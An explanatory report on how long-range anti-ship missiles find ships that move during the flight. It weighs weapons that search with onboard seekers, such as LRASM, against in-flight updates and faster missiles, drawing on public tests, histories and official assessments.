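# Moving Ships, Long Missile Flights and the Case for Weapons That Find Their Target Again

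## How a long-range weapon finds a ship that has moved

An anti-ship missile is a guided weapon that a warship, submarine, aircraft or truck parked on a coast can launch at a vessel at sea. Since the 1960s, such missiles have sunk or damaged destroyers, tankers and container ships. Early models flew a few tens of kilometres. Several current ones fly hundreds, one American model flies about 1,850, and some slow propeller-driven attack drones may fly farther. The longer the flight, the farther the ship may have moved from its position at launch by the time the weapon arrives.

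Suppose an aircraft spots a warship steaming at 30 knots, about 56 km/h, and reports its position. Ten minutes later, a missile battery 280 km away fires a cruise missile that flies somewhat below the speed of sound and takes about twenty minutes to get there. By then half an hour has passed since the sighting, and the ship may be 28 km from the reported position, in any direction. A missile that simply flies to that position may arrive over empty sea.

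Two delays make up that half hour. The ten minutes between the last sighting of the ship and the launch are the data age, which depends on sensors, radio links and people. The twenty minutes from launch to arrival are the flight time, which depends on distance and the weapon's speed.

### Why the launcher cannot see its target

The battery relies on an aircraft's report because its own radar cannot reach the ship. Most radars use radio waves that travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curvature hides a ship beyond a certain distance, called the radar horizon. For a radar at height *H*, the geometric horizon is about √(2*RH*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius, some 6,400 km. A radar 25 metres above the water therefore has a horizon of about 18 km. A target 25 metres high adds another 18 km, so the radar can detect it at about 36 km. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards,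 which increases this range to about 41 km, roughly a seventh of the distance in the example.

The usual way to see farther is to raise the sensor. The same formula gives a horizon of nearly 360 km from an aircraft at 10 km altitude. Some large land-based radars also detect ships far past the ordinary horizon by reflecting their signals off the upper atmosphere, but they locate the ships only roughly. Engineers and officers call any target beyond the reach of the launching platform's own sensors "over the horizon".

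Most modern anti-ship missiles fly much farther than the sensors on their launchers can detect a ship. Mosier's *A System of Systems Analysis is Needed for Maritime Strike* lists five American examples, carried by ships, trucks and aircraft, with ranges from 115 to 1,000 nautical miles (about 210 to 1,850 km). Mosier, a former naval flight officer who later worked on intelligence at the Pentagon, concludes that each missile depends on targeting data from another source. Aircraft have traditionally supplied this data, but he argues that Chinese air-to-air missiles with ranges of about 400 km now push American reconnaissance aircraft back into protected airspace, leaving satellites to supply more of it.

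### From the sighting to the launch

The first position comes from a sensor that usually belongs to another unit and often to another service. In a 2025 exercise described by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, a Navy P-8A patrol aircraft sent identification and targeting data to a Marine regiment's fires cell, which had delegated authority over targeting. The cell gave technical fire direction to a missile battery, which did not need to see any ships itself. The battery then simulated attacks on vessels crossing the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, without firing live missiles.

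The chain is longer when the sensor is a satellite. According to Mosier, somebody first requests the observation, somebody else weighs that request against competing ones, and planners then assign a satellite, which must wait until its orbit brings it within view. After it collects the data, a ground station or a ship processes them, and the result goes to the launching unit. Each step adds to the data age. Even a sharp image is of little use if it arrives an hour late, because a ship at 30 knots can travel 56 km in that time.

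Planners can correct for part of the delay by dead reckoning, which means predicting the ship's current position from its last known course and speed. If the warship in the example was heading east when the aircraft saw it, dead reckoning puts it 28 km farther east after half an hour. This works as long as the ship holds its course. If the ship reverses soon after the sighting, it will be about 28 km west of where the aircraft saw it, and the prediction will be off by about 56 km, twice the error of assuming the ship had not moved.

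The ship's position can therefore be given only as a patch of sea, the area of uncertainty, which grows from the moment of the last sighting. The U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985) explained how to calculate its size for a drone sent to find an enemy about 1,000 miles away. The radius of the circle is the error in the original report plus the ship's estimated speed multiplied by the time that has passed, called the "time-late". In that scenario the original report was accurate only to about 100 miles, so the circle had a radius of about 100 miles before the ship had moved.

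Whoever decides to fire needs to know more than the target's position, because there are also ships at sea that nobody wants to hit. The 1985 article describes how, during the Second World War, the American cutter *Northland* was searching for survivors of torpedoed merchant ships when she strayed within six miles of the battle in which the Royal Navy sank the German battleship *Bismarck*. British gunners mistook her for one of the *Bismarck*'s escorts, trained their guns on her and identified her only at the last moment. Those gunners could see her, but an officer who fires over the horizon relies on a report about the target and, if there is one, a report about the ships near it.

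### In flight

After launch, the weapon has to steer most of the way without any view of the ship. *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010) divides the flight of a typical guided missile into three phases. The article comes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Navy. It deals mainly with missiles that intercept aircraft and other missiles, but the same phases apply to missiles aimed at ships. In the boost phase, a rocket brings the missile up to speed and onto roughly the right path. During midcourse, the missile travels most of the distance and may receive information from outside. In the terminal phase, its own sensor detects the target and steers it in.

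Through boost and midcourse the missile depends on navigation, which means working out its own position. An inertial navigation system does this by measuring every acceleration and turn and adding them up from a known starting point, which the launching platform can supply, but small errors accumulate. Riedel, Hall and colleagues (2010) note in *Guidance and Navigation in the Global Engagement Department* that all navigation systems drift and need updates, which can come from satellite signals such as GPS, star sightings, or comparing the ground below with stored maps and pictures. The Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, kept its map-matching and picture-matching systems after it gained GPS because an enemy may jam the satellite signal.

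A weapon that tracks its own position accurately can hit a fixed target on land. A power station stays at its coordinates, so the weapon can fly there and dive, even if the sighting is old and the flight lasts all night. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has launched in large numbers at Ukraine, does this cheaply. According to RUSI's *Russia’s Iranian-Made UAVs*, it costs perhaps $20,000 to $30,000 and navigates with a commercial-grade inertial system and two satellite services, the American GPS and the Russian GLONASS. United24 Media's *What are Iranian Shahed drones capable of* likewise describes it as a weapon for striking a fixed target along a preprogrammed route.

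If a ship has moved, even perfect navigation only brings the weapon to the ship's old position. Palumbo explained that inertial guidance suits a known set of coordinates but fails against a target that manoeuvres unpredictably or whose location nobody knows precisely at launch. RUSI similarly noted that a drone usually needs some kind of onboard sensor to hit a moving target.

The other way to follow the ship is to send the weapon mid-course updates, which are new target positions or orders sent while it is flying. The position comes from an outside sensor, and the message has to cross a radio link that may run through a relay aircraft or a satellite. The links differ in what they can carry. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Ships Ahoy! The Harpoon Missile Family*, a planned upgrade of the Harpoon, the US Navy's long-serving anti-ship missile, would have had a two-way link that let controllers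 receive the missile's radar picture, redirect it to a different target and confirm hits. The Navy dropped that upgrade. The Maritime Strike Tomahawk has a two-way link, which it combines with GPS-assisted guidance, a radio-frequency seeker and an infrared imaging sensor, according to Sauer and Fabey (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*. They judged that the United States probably used it in combat for the first time in that conflict.

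A series of updates on a ship is more useful than the same number of isolated sightings. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000), a study for the US Navy, explained that if the targeting system can tell that successive reports concern the same object, it can use them to estimate speed and heading and predict the next position. Dead reckoning is much more reliable when it is based on recent movement.

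In this report, update denial means any loss of mid-course updates, whether an enemy jams the link, the sensor or relay is lost, or the launching side deliberately keeps radio silence. The weapon then has only the last target position it received and perhaps the target's course and speed.

### The seeker

Near the end of the flight, a sensor in the weapon's nose called the seeker takes over. It detects a target and steers the weapon to it. From then on, the weapon locates the ship itself.

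Palumbo described three kinds of seeker. A passive seeker picks up heat or radio signals that the target gives off. A semi-active seeker needs someone else to point a radar or laser at the target and homes on the reflection, so whoever points it largely determines what the missile hits. An active seeker carries its own transmitter and needs no outside help once it has locked on. Because transmitters need power and add weight, designers usually reserve active homing for the last stretch, after some other form of guidance has brought the missile close. Harpoon follows that pattern. *Harpoon*, a page by the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, describes it as an over-the-horizon missile that combines mid-course guidance with an active radar seeker.

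A seeker can lock on to its target before or after launch. With lock-on before launch, used by some short-range missiles, the seeker is already tracking the target when the missile is fired, and the operator can check what it is tracking. With lock-on after launch, the missile flies towards a predicted position and its seeker acquires the target on the way. A ship over the horizon requires lock-on after launch, because a seeker on the launcher can see no farther than the launcher's other sensors. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that United States policy treats lock-on-after-launch homing munitions as an example of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. It is disputed whether that label fits every missile that searches for its target.

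When the seeker switches on, it can detect a ship only within a limited area, which missile crews call the acquisition basket. If the whole area of uncertainty fits inside the basket, the seeker can reach the ship wherever it has turned. If the area of uncertainty is larger, the ship may be outside the basket. A fresh update can then move the basket to the right place, or the weapon can search beyond its first field of view. Finding the ship again with the weapon's own sensors, without outside help after the last update, is called onboard reacquisition. According to Mosier, the missile must reach the area of uncertainty and begin its search before the ship has had time to leave it.

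A National Research Council study gave two conditions for reacquiring a target. The target must lie within the area the sensor can cover, and the search must find it before the sensor mistakes another object for the target. The study called such objects false contacts.

The committee compared weapons with and without a seeker against a target moving at 40 knots. It was mainly concerned with vehicles on land, though it counted patrol boats among moving targets. A weapon that could not find its target again and had a lethal radius of 200 feet (about 60 metres) needed a position report every five seconds, accurate to 70 feet and less than one second old. With a simple seeker, and with false contacts 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) apart, the weapon needed a report only every 30 seconds, accurate to 500 feet and less than 2.5 seconds old.

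The seeker greatly reduced the demands on the link, but the weapon still needed close supervision, with a report every half minute. The density of false contacts affected that result more than anything else. Open ocean has fewer false contacts than the landscape the committee considered, but a busy strait or harbour approach does not.

### How fast the weapons fly

Everything above depends on how long the weapon is in the air, which varies by a factor of more than thirty between classes of weapon. The speeds of the three missiles in the table come from Mosier, and the drone's speed comes from CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*. The Standard Missile 6 began as an air-defence weapon and can also attack ships; the Precision Strike Missile is an Army ballistic missile. The flight times are distance divided by speed.

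| Class | Example | Speed | Time to fly 200 km | Time to fly its full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven attack drone | Shahed-136 | 180 km/h | 67 minutes | 5.5 to 14 hours (1,000–2,500 km) |
| Subsonic cruise missile | Maritime Strike Tomahawk | 830 km/h | 14 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes (1,850 km) |
| Supersonic missile | Standard Missile 6 | 4,300 km/h | 3 minutes | 3 minutes (240 km) |
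| Ballistic missile | Precision Strike Missile | 6,200 km/h | 2 minutes | 6 minutes (650 km) |

These times are rough because they use a single figure for a whole flight, although a ballistic missile speeds up and slows down along its arc and a cruise missile rarely flies in a straight line. The drone's range is also uncertain. The top of the CSIS estimate, 2,500 km, matches the figure on a poster that Iran's Revolutionary Guards displayed. Janes reported that figure along with a speed of 185 km/h.

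Mosier lists two more American subsonic missiles, the Naval Strike Missile and the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), with the same speed as the Tomahawk but much shorter ranges, so their longest flights last about 15 and 27 minutes.

Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and stay mostly inside the atmosphere, aim to combine long range with short flights. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* gives flight times of 15 to 30 minutes to targets thousands of kilometres away. Over the several hundred miles more typical of an attack on a ship, the Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) gives up to an hour for a traditional cruise missile and ten minutes or less for a hypersonic one. A ship at 30 knots moves about 9 km in ten minutes and 56 km in an hour.

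A faster missile shortens only the flight time. If the sighting was already forty minutes old when the crew fired, the ship could have moved up to 37 km before launch, whatever the missile's speed.

### The argument under examination

From these facts many engineers, officers and officials have drawn a conclusion about how such weapons ought to work. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The ship moves, so its last reported position is out of date by the time the weapon arrives.
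2. The ship is out of the launcher's sight, so its position has to come from another sensor, and comes late.
3. Mid-course updates may fail in war.
4. So the weapon must be able to search for the ship with its own sensors.

Some critics and some supporters also argue that a weapon that searches for its target takes over part of the choice of target from the people who launched it.

The premises show only that a weapon which cannot search will sometimes miss. To conclude that a weapon must be able to search, one also has to assume that it would otherwise miss often, and that searching is a better remedy than a faster missile or a more robust data link. How far the premises fall short of the conclusion depends first on how far ships move during the missile's flight compared with the area its seeker can search. If that area is wide and the flight is short, the weapon may need to do little more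 than switch its seeker on.

How often a weapon would have to find a ship without help depends on whether updates reach it in wartime. Jamming is common, but a missile may need only one update, received late in its flight. The combat record since the 1960s also matters because it shows which ships searching missiles have hit, including ships that nobody had aimed at.

The last question is when approving a launch amounts to choosing the ship. Suppose an officer approves a shot at one warship, and the missile's seeker switches on over a stretch of sea that also holds a freighter. The officer has chosen a target, but which ship the missile hits may still depend on how well its seeker can tell the two apart and on how much the officer knew about that stretch of sea when giving the order.

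## The case for letting the weapon find the ship again by itself

The United States Navy has already acted on the argument for a weapon that searches for its target. Its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is a stealthy, subsonic cruise missile launched from aircraft. The Navy developed it with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to rely less on outside help than earlier missiles. Officials, manufacturers and strategists all favour such weapons but make different claims about them, and the Navy's claim is fairly modest.

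### What the Navy wanted

The US Pacific Fleet declared an urgent need for a new anti-ship weapon in 2008, according to DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational testing office covering fiscal year 2024. DARPA started work in response the following year, with the Navy and Air Force. The Navy made the missile a formal programme of its own in February 2014, according to DARPA's *LRASM Prototype is Three-for-Three on Successful Flight Tests* (2015).

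NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* says that the weapon depends less on reconnaissance platforms, network links and GPS where an enemy is using electronic warfare. Its "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" are said to let it work with "less-precise target cueing data", meaning a rougher report of where the target is. An officer could therefore fire with less certainty about the ship's position than an older missile would allow, and send fewer mid-course updates.

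DARPA explained in *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) that modern air defences keep attackers at a distance. To hit a particular warship from that far away, a force may have to launch several missiles or rely on radar aircraft and satellites, which "may not always be available".

LRASM first flies to a set point by GPS and then uses its own sensors. Janes describes a passive sensor that picks up radio signals over a wide area and an infrared imaging seeker for the final approach. The missile can also receive mid-course updates by data link, which can shrink the area it has to search.

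The missile therefore still uses outside help when it can get it. Some descriptions claim more independence for it than the Navy does. Naval News' *BAE Systems to deliver advanced stealth missile sensors for LRASM* says that BAE Systems' sensor lets the missile find and attack defended ships "without relying on external intelligence and navigation data". That cannot be true of the whole attack, because somebody has to tell the missile where to start looking. Army Recognition, a trade publication, gives a more careful account, in which the Navy still has to detect and identify the ship, plan the mission and clear the shot under its rules of engagement, but no longer has to support the missile continuously at the end of the flight.

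### The tests

The prototype made its first free flight on 27 August 2013, when a B-1 bomber from Texas released it over the sea test range off southern California. The missile followed a planned route until about halfway to its destination, when, according to DARPA, it switched to autonomous guidance. It then detected a moving unmanned ship 260 feet (79 metres) long and struck it at the intended spot with an inert warhead. DARPA had designed the flight mainly to check how the missile flew and how its sensors performed, so the hit went beyond the test's main aims.

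Defense Media Network reported that the range held three unmanned ships, all giving off radio signals. The missile detected all three by those signals, identified the one it was meant to hit, locked on with its infrared seeker and struck within several feet of the programmed point. Artie Mabbett, DARPA's programme manager, told the magazine, "We have taken a basic waypoint-following cruise missile and added brains to it."

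This is good evidence that a missile can find a moving ship and pick it out from others nearby. It is weaker evidence of how the missile would perform in war, because the targets were transmitting and DARPA did not report any merchant traffic among them or any attempt to jam the missile.

In the second test, later in 2013, the missile had more help. Air & Space Forces Magazine, relaying an announcement by Lockheed Martin, its manufacturer, reported that the B-1B sent targeting updates during the flight and that the missile then switched to autonomous guidance, found and verified the target, and hit it. The third test, in February 2015, covered low-altitude flight and obstacle avoidance. After the Navy took over, it again launched the missile from a B-1B over the same range. Defense Daily reported this as the first test of the whole sequence of identifying and attacking a moving target at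 sea.

The Navy declared the missile ready for early use on the B-1B in December 2018 and on its own F/A-18 fighters in November 2019. Testers noticed limits in the first version, and in early 2020 DOT&E recommended that the Navy test the next version, LRASM 1.1, under "the full set of expected operational conditions".

In March 2024, F/A-18s fired four LRASM 1.1 missiles at one moving target. European Security & Defence (2024) reported Lockheed Martin's announcement that the test had met all its objectives and reinforced "high confidence in the weapon's capabilities". The testing office, DOT&E, was less reassured than the Navy. It agreed that the missile could hit its target, but only under the "benign" conditions of the test, and it had too little data to judge whether LRASM 1.1 would be effective in combat. The Navy had simulated harsher conditions on computers, and DOT&E wanted more realistic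 live tests, partly to check those simulations. The Navy had already issued the missile to its units in November 2023, before the test.

DOT&E planned to give its full assessment in a classified report in 2025. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) still described LRASM 1.1 as undergoing operational testing. The F-35C flights in that article, which ended in April 2026, tested how the aircraft handles with the missile attached, not how well the missile searches for its target.

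The manufacturers' accounts of the missile are harder to weigh, partly because they stress different things. BAE Systems (2013) said after the first test that its sensor "autonomously located and targeted a moving surface ship", which matches DARPA's account. Lockheed Martin's *LRASM Media Kit* says that the missile engages "pre-determined targets", which leaves the choice of ship to people. DARPA called the missile autonomous in 2013 and semi-autonomous in a later summary, and the two terms have different meanings in American weapons policy.

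### A longer flight and a new link

The Navy is now developing a longer-range version called LRASM C-3. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives its range as nearly 1,000 miles (1,600 km), against 200 to 300 miles for the earliest version. At the speed of a Tomahawk, the longest flight would take almost two hours, and a ship steaming at 30 knots could cover more than 100 km in that time. Longer range therefore strengthens the case for a missile that can search for its target.

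The magazine also reports that the C-3 will use AI to plan its route, tell targets apart and coordinate attacks, even under heavy jamming, but it quotes no Navy official on this. The contract notice behind the story, which EnvZone reprinted in August 2025, describes a $48.1 million payment for engineering work, material and test missiles. DOT&E lists the improvements as greater range, an updated library of enemy targets and communication beyond the line of sight. Those improvements may well include better software for recognising ships, but DOT&E's list does not use the term AI.

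The new communication link is surprising because the Navy built LRASM to depend less on links and is now adding one that reaches farther. Supporters of searching weapons can fairly reply that a missile may use a link when it has one and search when it does not, roughly as in the second test in 2013. But the Navy evidently does not regard onboard search as a full substitute for updates on a two-hour flight. It had planned to have the C-3 ready for early use between July and September 2026.

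### What happens when the link fails

The argument from military necessity is that a force facing a capable enemy cannot do its job with weapons that need constant help. (Lawyers use "military necessity" in a narrower sense.) The argument has two parts.

First, a missile that needs an update and never gets one is wasted, and the crew that launched it has taken the risk for nothing. Links do fail in war, as drone crews in Ukraine know. Commanders who expect this will fire more missiles at each ship, which is one of the drawbacks DARPA named in 2013. A missile that can search for the ship itself still has a chance of hitting it without the update.

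This argument is convincing for long flights and old sightings. It is much weaker if the ship is still inside the acquisition basket when the missile arrives, because losing the update then makes no difference.

The second argument is that the enemy has fewer ways to stop the attack. A shot may depend on a patrol aircraft, a satellite, a ground station, a relay and a radio link, and losing any one of them can spoil it. A missile that finds the ship again by itself depends on fewer of them. The aircraft that launched it can also turn away sooner, because nobody has to stay within reach to guide the missile. Apps (2024) made a similar point about drones in a Reuters column, *Ukraine's Drone Success Shapes US Pacific 'Hellscape' Strategy*. He wrote that one way to reduce the risk from jamming is to put AI on the drone so that it can make its own targeting decisions. Another is to steer it through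 a cable, but he thought cables much less useful at sea.

Searching helps only after launch, however, so an enemy can still prevent the attack by driving off the patrol aircraft and blinding the satellites needed for the first sighting. It also lets the enemy attack the weapon's ability to recognise its target. The Hoover Institution's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a book chapter on drones written around early 2025, warns that false signals can lead drones to waste their munitions on phantom targets. It adds that heavy reliance on autonomy exposes commanders to attacks that deceive the software, while heavy reliance on human operators may slow their decisions. The chapter makes that point about drones that fly alongside fighters, but a missile that compares what it detects with a stored library faces much the same problem.

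### Whether a searching weapon is safer for other ships

Supporters can also argue that a searching weapon endangers bystanders less. LRASM's backers come close to saying so. NAVAIR credits the missile with an "enhanced ability to discriminate", though the context suggests that this mainly means picking the right warship out of a group. BAE Systems likewise described its sensor as a means of attacking selected ships within an enemy formation. But a missile that can tell a cruiser from its escorts ought to be able to tell both from a tanker, freighter or ferry.

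How much safer that makes the missile depends on what it replaces. Some missiles home on the first radar echo their seekers detect, whatever ship produces it. A missile that checks its target before attacking is clearly an improvement on those, provided the check works.

A searching missile compares less favourably with a weapon that dives on an old position. The ship has usually moved on, so that weapon will most likely hit empty water, whereas a searching missile may come across a ship that nobody had in mind at launch. If it crashes into the sea when nothing it finds matches its assigned target, other ships are about as safe as they would be from a weapon with no seeker, but they are in more danger if it attacks the nearest candidate instead.

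The Navy's own reasons for wanting the missile raise a further difficulty. Mabbett praised it for working "without depending on lots of a priori knowledge", and NAVAIR values its tolerance for imprecise data. But an officer who fires on a rough report probably also knows less about which other ships are in the area. The missile's ability to recognise ships has to make up for that ignorance before it can make anybody safer. A library of enemy warships helps the missile confirm that it has found a destroyer, but it is less clear how well the library helps with a fishing vessel or a ferry, which may not be in it.

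### Slow drones and a war over Taiwan

The case for searching is strongest for slow attack drones. A propeller-driven drone flying 500 km at 180 km/h, the speed of the Shahed-136, takes about two and three-quarter hours. In that time a ship at 30 knots can move about 154 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in about 75,000 square kilometres of open sea, roughly twice the size of Taiwan. Without updates or some way to search, the drone has almost no chance of hitting it.

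American commanders have nevertheless put drones near the centre of their plans for defending Taiwan. According to Apps, Admiral John Aquilino, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, said in August 2023 that he wanted to be able to hit 1,000 targets within 24 hours. His successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to hold off an invasion until reinforcements arrived. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to buy tens of thousands of cheap air, surface and underwater drones. The concept behind it, according to the Hoover chapter, is "All-Domain Attritable Autonomy", where "attritable" means cheap enough to lose.

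These plans assume that the drones will reach moving ships, but there is little public information about how. The Pentagon had disclosed no details of the Hellscape plan when the Hoover chapter appeared. Among the weapons the chapter lists, Taiwan's Teng Yun resembles the American Reaper, a large drone that people fly from a ground station, so it needs a working link. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang seeks out enemy radars, so it can find a ship by itself if the ship's radar is transmitting. For the small Marine units that would fight from islands near Taiwan, the chapter suggests using drones to carry messages if the enemy jams satellite communications. Restoring the link this way would reduce the need for a drone to search by itself.

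According to the chapter, letting drones search on their own would probably not work yet, because it is unclear whether they can make good decisions without human operators when jamming has disrupted their sensors and communications. It also describes swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, as generally not robust enough for complex combat missions. Heavy onboard computing uses power and shortens range, and defences against deception make a drone more expensive. Cheap attack drones are attractive for their long range and low price, and a good search sensor makes both harder to achieve.

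Geography may matter as much as technology here. An invasion fleet would cross a strait only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and ships unloading off a beach hardly move. A drone launched from Taiwan might reach them in less than an hour, and its operators would know roughly where to send it. Finding the ships would be easier than telling a landing ship from a merchant vessel in such crowded water. Hitting warships far out in the Philippine Sea would depend much more on search.

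### What supporters still have to show

The official case for LRASM rests on a prediction that, in a war with a capable enemy, outside help will often fail and even one update late in the flight will often not get through. The Navy's decision to give the C-3 a longer-reaching link suggests it has some hope that updates will arrive. The case also requires the missile to search a wider area as its range grows, because a sensor that finds a ship after a half-hour flight may not cover enough sea after two hours.

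The claim that the missile will attack the right ship is the least tested in public. The published trials show hits on targets that testers set up under easy conditions, and DOT&E's fuller assessments are classified, so outsiders may not be able to check the claim until the missile is used in a war. There is even less evidence for slow drones, because no public test on the scale of LRASM's has shown that a cheap drone can find a particular ship in crowded water without help.

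Supporters also have to show that a better seeker is worth more than a tougher link or a faster missile for the same money.

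## The case for keeping the weapon updated, or making it faster

A ship's movement can also be an argument for watching it more closely. If someone tracks the ship after launch and keeps sending its position to the missile, people can keep correcting the aim until shortly before impact. A faster missile gives the ship less time to move. Navies have pursued both ideas since the Cold War. The newest American weapons combine one or both with a seeker, so much of the disagreement is now about how much the missile should rely on its seeker.

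### Soviet aircraft and silent American submarines

Using an observer to correct a weapon's aim is older than guided missiles. During Second World War landings, an officer who could see a target radioed its grid position to a warship that could not, watched where the first shells fell and adjusted the aim until the shells were on target. *Outlaw Shark*, a history of over-the-horizon targeting by Holland, a retired officer, traces the later systems back to this practice.

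The Soviet navy did something similar with missiles. Soviet aircraft spotted enemy ships and passed updates to the missiles after launch, according to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog. The Tu-95RT, a reconnaissance version of the long-range Bear bomber, was a vital part of this system.

The method was risky for the aircraft, which had to stay within radar range of the enemy fleet while the missiles were in the air. Even at high altitude, that meant coming within a few hundred kilometres of a carrier's fighters. The launching submarine also had to coordinate with the aircraft. According to a reply beneath the blog post, this dependence on aircraft was one of the main reasons the Soviet Union took so long to build a missile submarine that could fire underwater.

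American submarines could not work this way, because their doctrine put stealth first. But by the 1970s the US Navy wanted to fire Tomahawks at ships 250 nautical miles (about 460 km) away. According to Holland, a submarine's own sensors reach about 10 nautical miles and those of a large surface warship about 30. One option was to build new targeting satellites, which would have been very expensive. Some officers argued that the Navy's existing surveillance systems collected the necessary information, and that the task was to combine it and deliver it before it went out of date.

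Budget managers in the Office of the Secretary of Defense refused to fund research on the problem. Rear Admiral Guy Shaffer, who ran the Navy's command and communications projects, found the money for an experiment anyway and called it Outlaw Shark. In January 1976 Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the cruise missile project, added $700,000.

The experiment used intelligence that the Navy was already collecting for an aircraft carrier in the Mediterranean. A computer at the submarine headquarters in Naples copied the data, condensed them and relayed them to a second computer aboard a submarine. The second computer compared them with the submarine's own position and contacts. According to Holland, the data arrived as little as six minutes after detection.

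The permanent system drew on many more sensors. Clusters of satellites orbiting almost 700 miles up could detect signals from an area 3,500 miles across, though only from ships that were transmitting. Ground stations worked out each ship's position, speed and heading. The Navy's Ocean Surveillance Information System combined these results with reports from other sources and predicted where the ships would go. It also tracked other vessels near the Soviet ships so that officers could tell them apart from the targets. Specialists measured tiny differences between individual radars to match a signal to a particular ship.

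Better radio links mattered as much as better sensors. Communications satellites sped up the Navy's broadcast to its ships from 75 to 2,400 bits per second. A submarine could send a very short request through a satellite and receive its messages within seconds, so it no longer had to expose an antenna for hours.

### How much time this saved

According to Naval Gazing, the delay between the sensor and the launching ship or submarine was typically "several hours" in the early 1970s and later fell to usually less than an hour. The figure is probably second-hand, since the blog credits Norman Friedman's book *Network-Centric Warfare* with most of its details about the targeting systems. Holland gives no typical delay for comparison. His six minutes was the best result in an exercise that used fresh intelligence, so it is compatible with an everyday delay of up to an hour but cannot confirm it.

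Everyday delays were probably much longer than six minutes, because many of the sensors did not report continuously and the system filled the gaps by dead reckoning. Even so, the gain was large if the figures are roughly right. A ship at 30 knots can travel about 220 km in four hours but only 56 km in one.

This solved only the problem of data age. Once the missile was in the air, nobody could correct its aim. That was acceptable for early Harpoons because they flew only about 60 miles and arrived before the ship had gone far. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile flew for much longer, so Locke wanted it to search for the ship near the end of its flight. In December 1976 the first one flew 175 nautical miles towards its target, then flew another 173 while searching, and found the ship 240 miles from the launch point. Holland describes this as the first flight of a long-range anti-ship cruise missile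 without any link to a controller.

The Americans therefore answered the update problem partly with a missile that searched for its target, but its results in one simulation were not very reassuring. Naval Gazing reports that the Navy simulated 139 launches in the 1980s. Seventeen missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ones, which leaves 61 that apparently hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended ship.

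The blog does not identify the simulation or describe how much traffic it included, so its numbers should be treated with some caution. They still support updating the missile in flight, because they suggest that good surveillance before launch did not make up for a lack of updates afterwards. A supporter of searching weapons could answer that seekers have improved since then. The 2013 LRASM test, in which the missile picked one unmanned ship out of three, is some evidence for that. According to the blog, the old missile might have been useful simply because it made Soviet captains fear an attack at any moment.

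After the Cold War, the Navy converted the missiles into land-attack versions but kept the surveillance network. While enforcing the blockade of Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, it used the network to direct ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels, so it didn't have to check every ship. Better tracking therefore has uses beyond aiming missiles, unlike a better seeker, which helps only the missile that carries it.

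### How an update reaches a missile

The Block IV Tomahawk entered service in 2004 with the link that the earlier anti-ship version lacked. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops*, controllers can use this two-way satellite link to redirect the missile in flight, or order it to circle an area and wait for instructions from a fleet's operations centre. The Navy mainly intended the missile for land targets, including ones that an enemy could move between attacks.

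On 27 January 2015 the Navy tried the link against a moving ship. The destroyer USS *Kidd* launched a Block IV near San Nicolas Island, off California, while a surveillance aircraft tracked the target. The update then travelled in stages, which Raytheon (2015), the missile's manufacturer, described after the test:

1. The missile set off on a route that planners had programmed before launch.
2. The aircraft sent real-time information about the ship to a mission-management centre at China Lake, a naval weapons station in California.
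3. The centre sent updated target data to the missile.
4. The missile changed course and struck the ship.

The Navy's own account, NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates synthetic guidance technology with Tomahawk missile*, also reports that the missile altered its course towards the ship after receiving position updates from surveillance aircraft. It was the first time a Tomahawk guided this way had hit a moving target at sea. "Synthetic guidance" here means steering the missile with outside reports instead of a seeker.

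Captain Joe Mauser, the Navy's programme manager for Tomahawk, said the test showed "the viability of long-range communications for position updates of moving targets". The test was also cheap, because the engineers built on communications that Tomahawk already used.

The difficulty comes in the last few seconds of flight. A 150-metre warship travelling at 30 knots moves its own length in about ten seconds, so a missile with no seeker for ships needs a very recent position, or a good prediction from one. The National Research Council estimated that a weapon without a seeker would need a report every five seconds. NAVAIR's account does not give the target ship's speed or the number of updates, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

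The test was easier than a wartime attack would be. StrategyPage (2015), a military news site, pointed out that the target ship did not try to shoot the missile down or mislead its guidance, and that a nearby aircraft was tracking the ship's exact position, though it said a drone or satellite could do this instead. Defense Industry Daily also thought that ships would become vulnerable to Tomahawks only if the tracking platform could survive the ships' defences.

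Two days after the first test, the *Kidd* fired another Tomahawk for Marines on San Nicolas Island who had called for fire on a land target, and it hit the point they designated. The purpose was to shorten planning before launch, so that the missile would launch with newer target data. Planning a mission for the previous version of Tomahawk took 80 hours, according to Defense Industry Daily, and Block IV cut this to one hour, which is still long when the target is a moving ship.

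### What a person can do with the link

Supporters of updates value the link for accuracy, but also because a controller who learns during the flight that the ship is a ferry, or that it has surrendered, may still be able to send the missile elsewhere. A weapon that searches alone can react to new facts only if its sensors can detect them and its designers expected them.

This benefit depends on somebody reviewing the information, but software can pass a track from a satellite to a missile without a person looking at it again. In that case the update moves the aim point, but nobody reconsiders whether to attack. If people do check each update, the ship keeps moving during the check.

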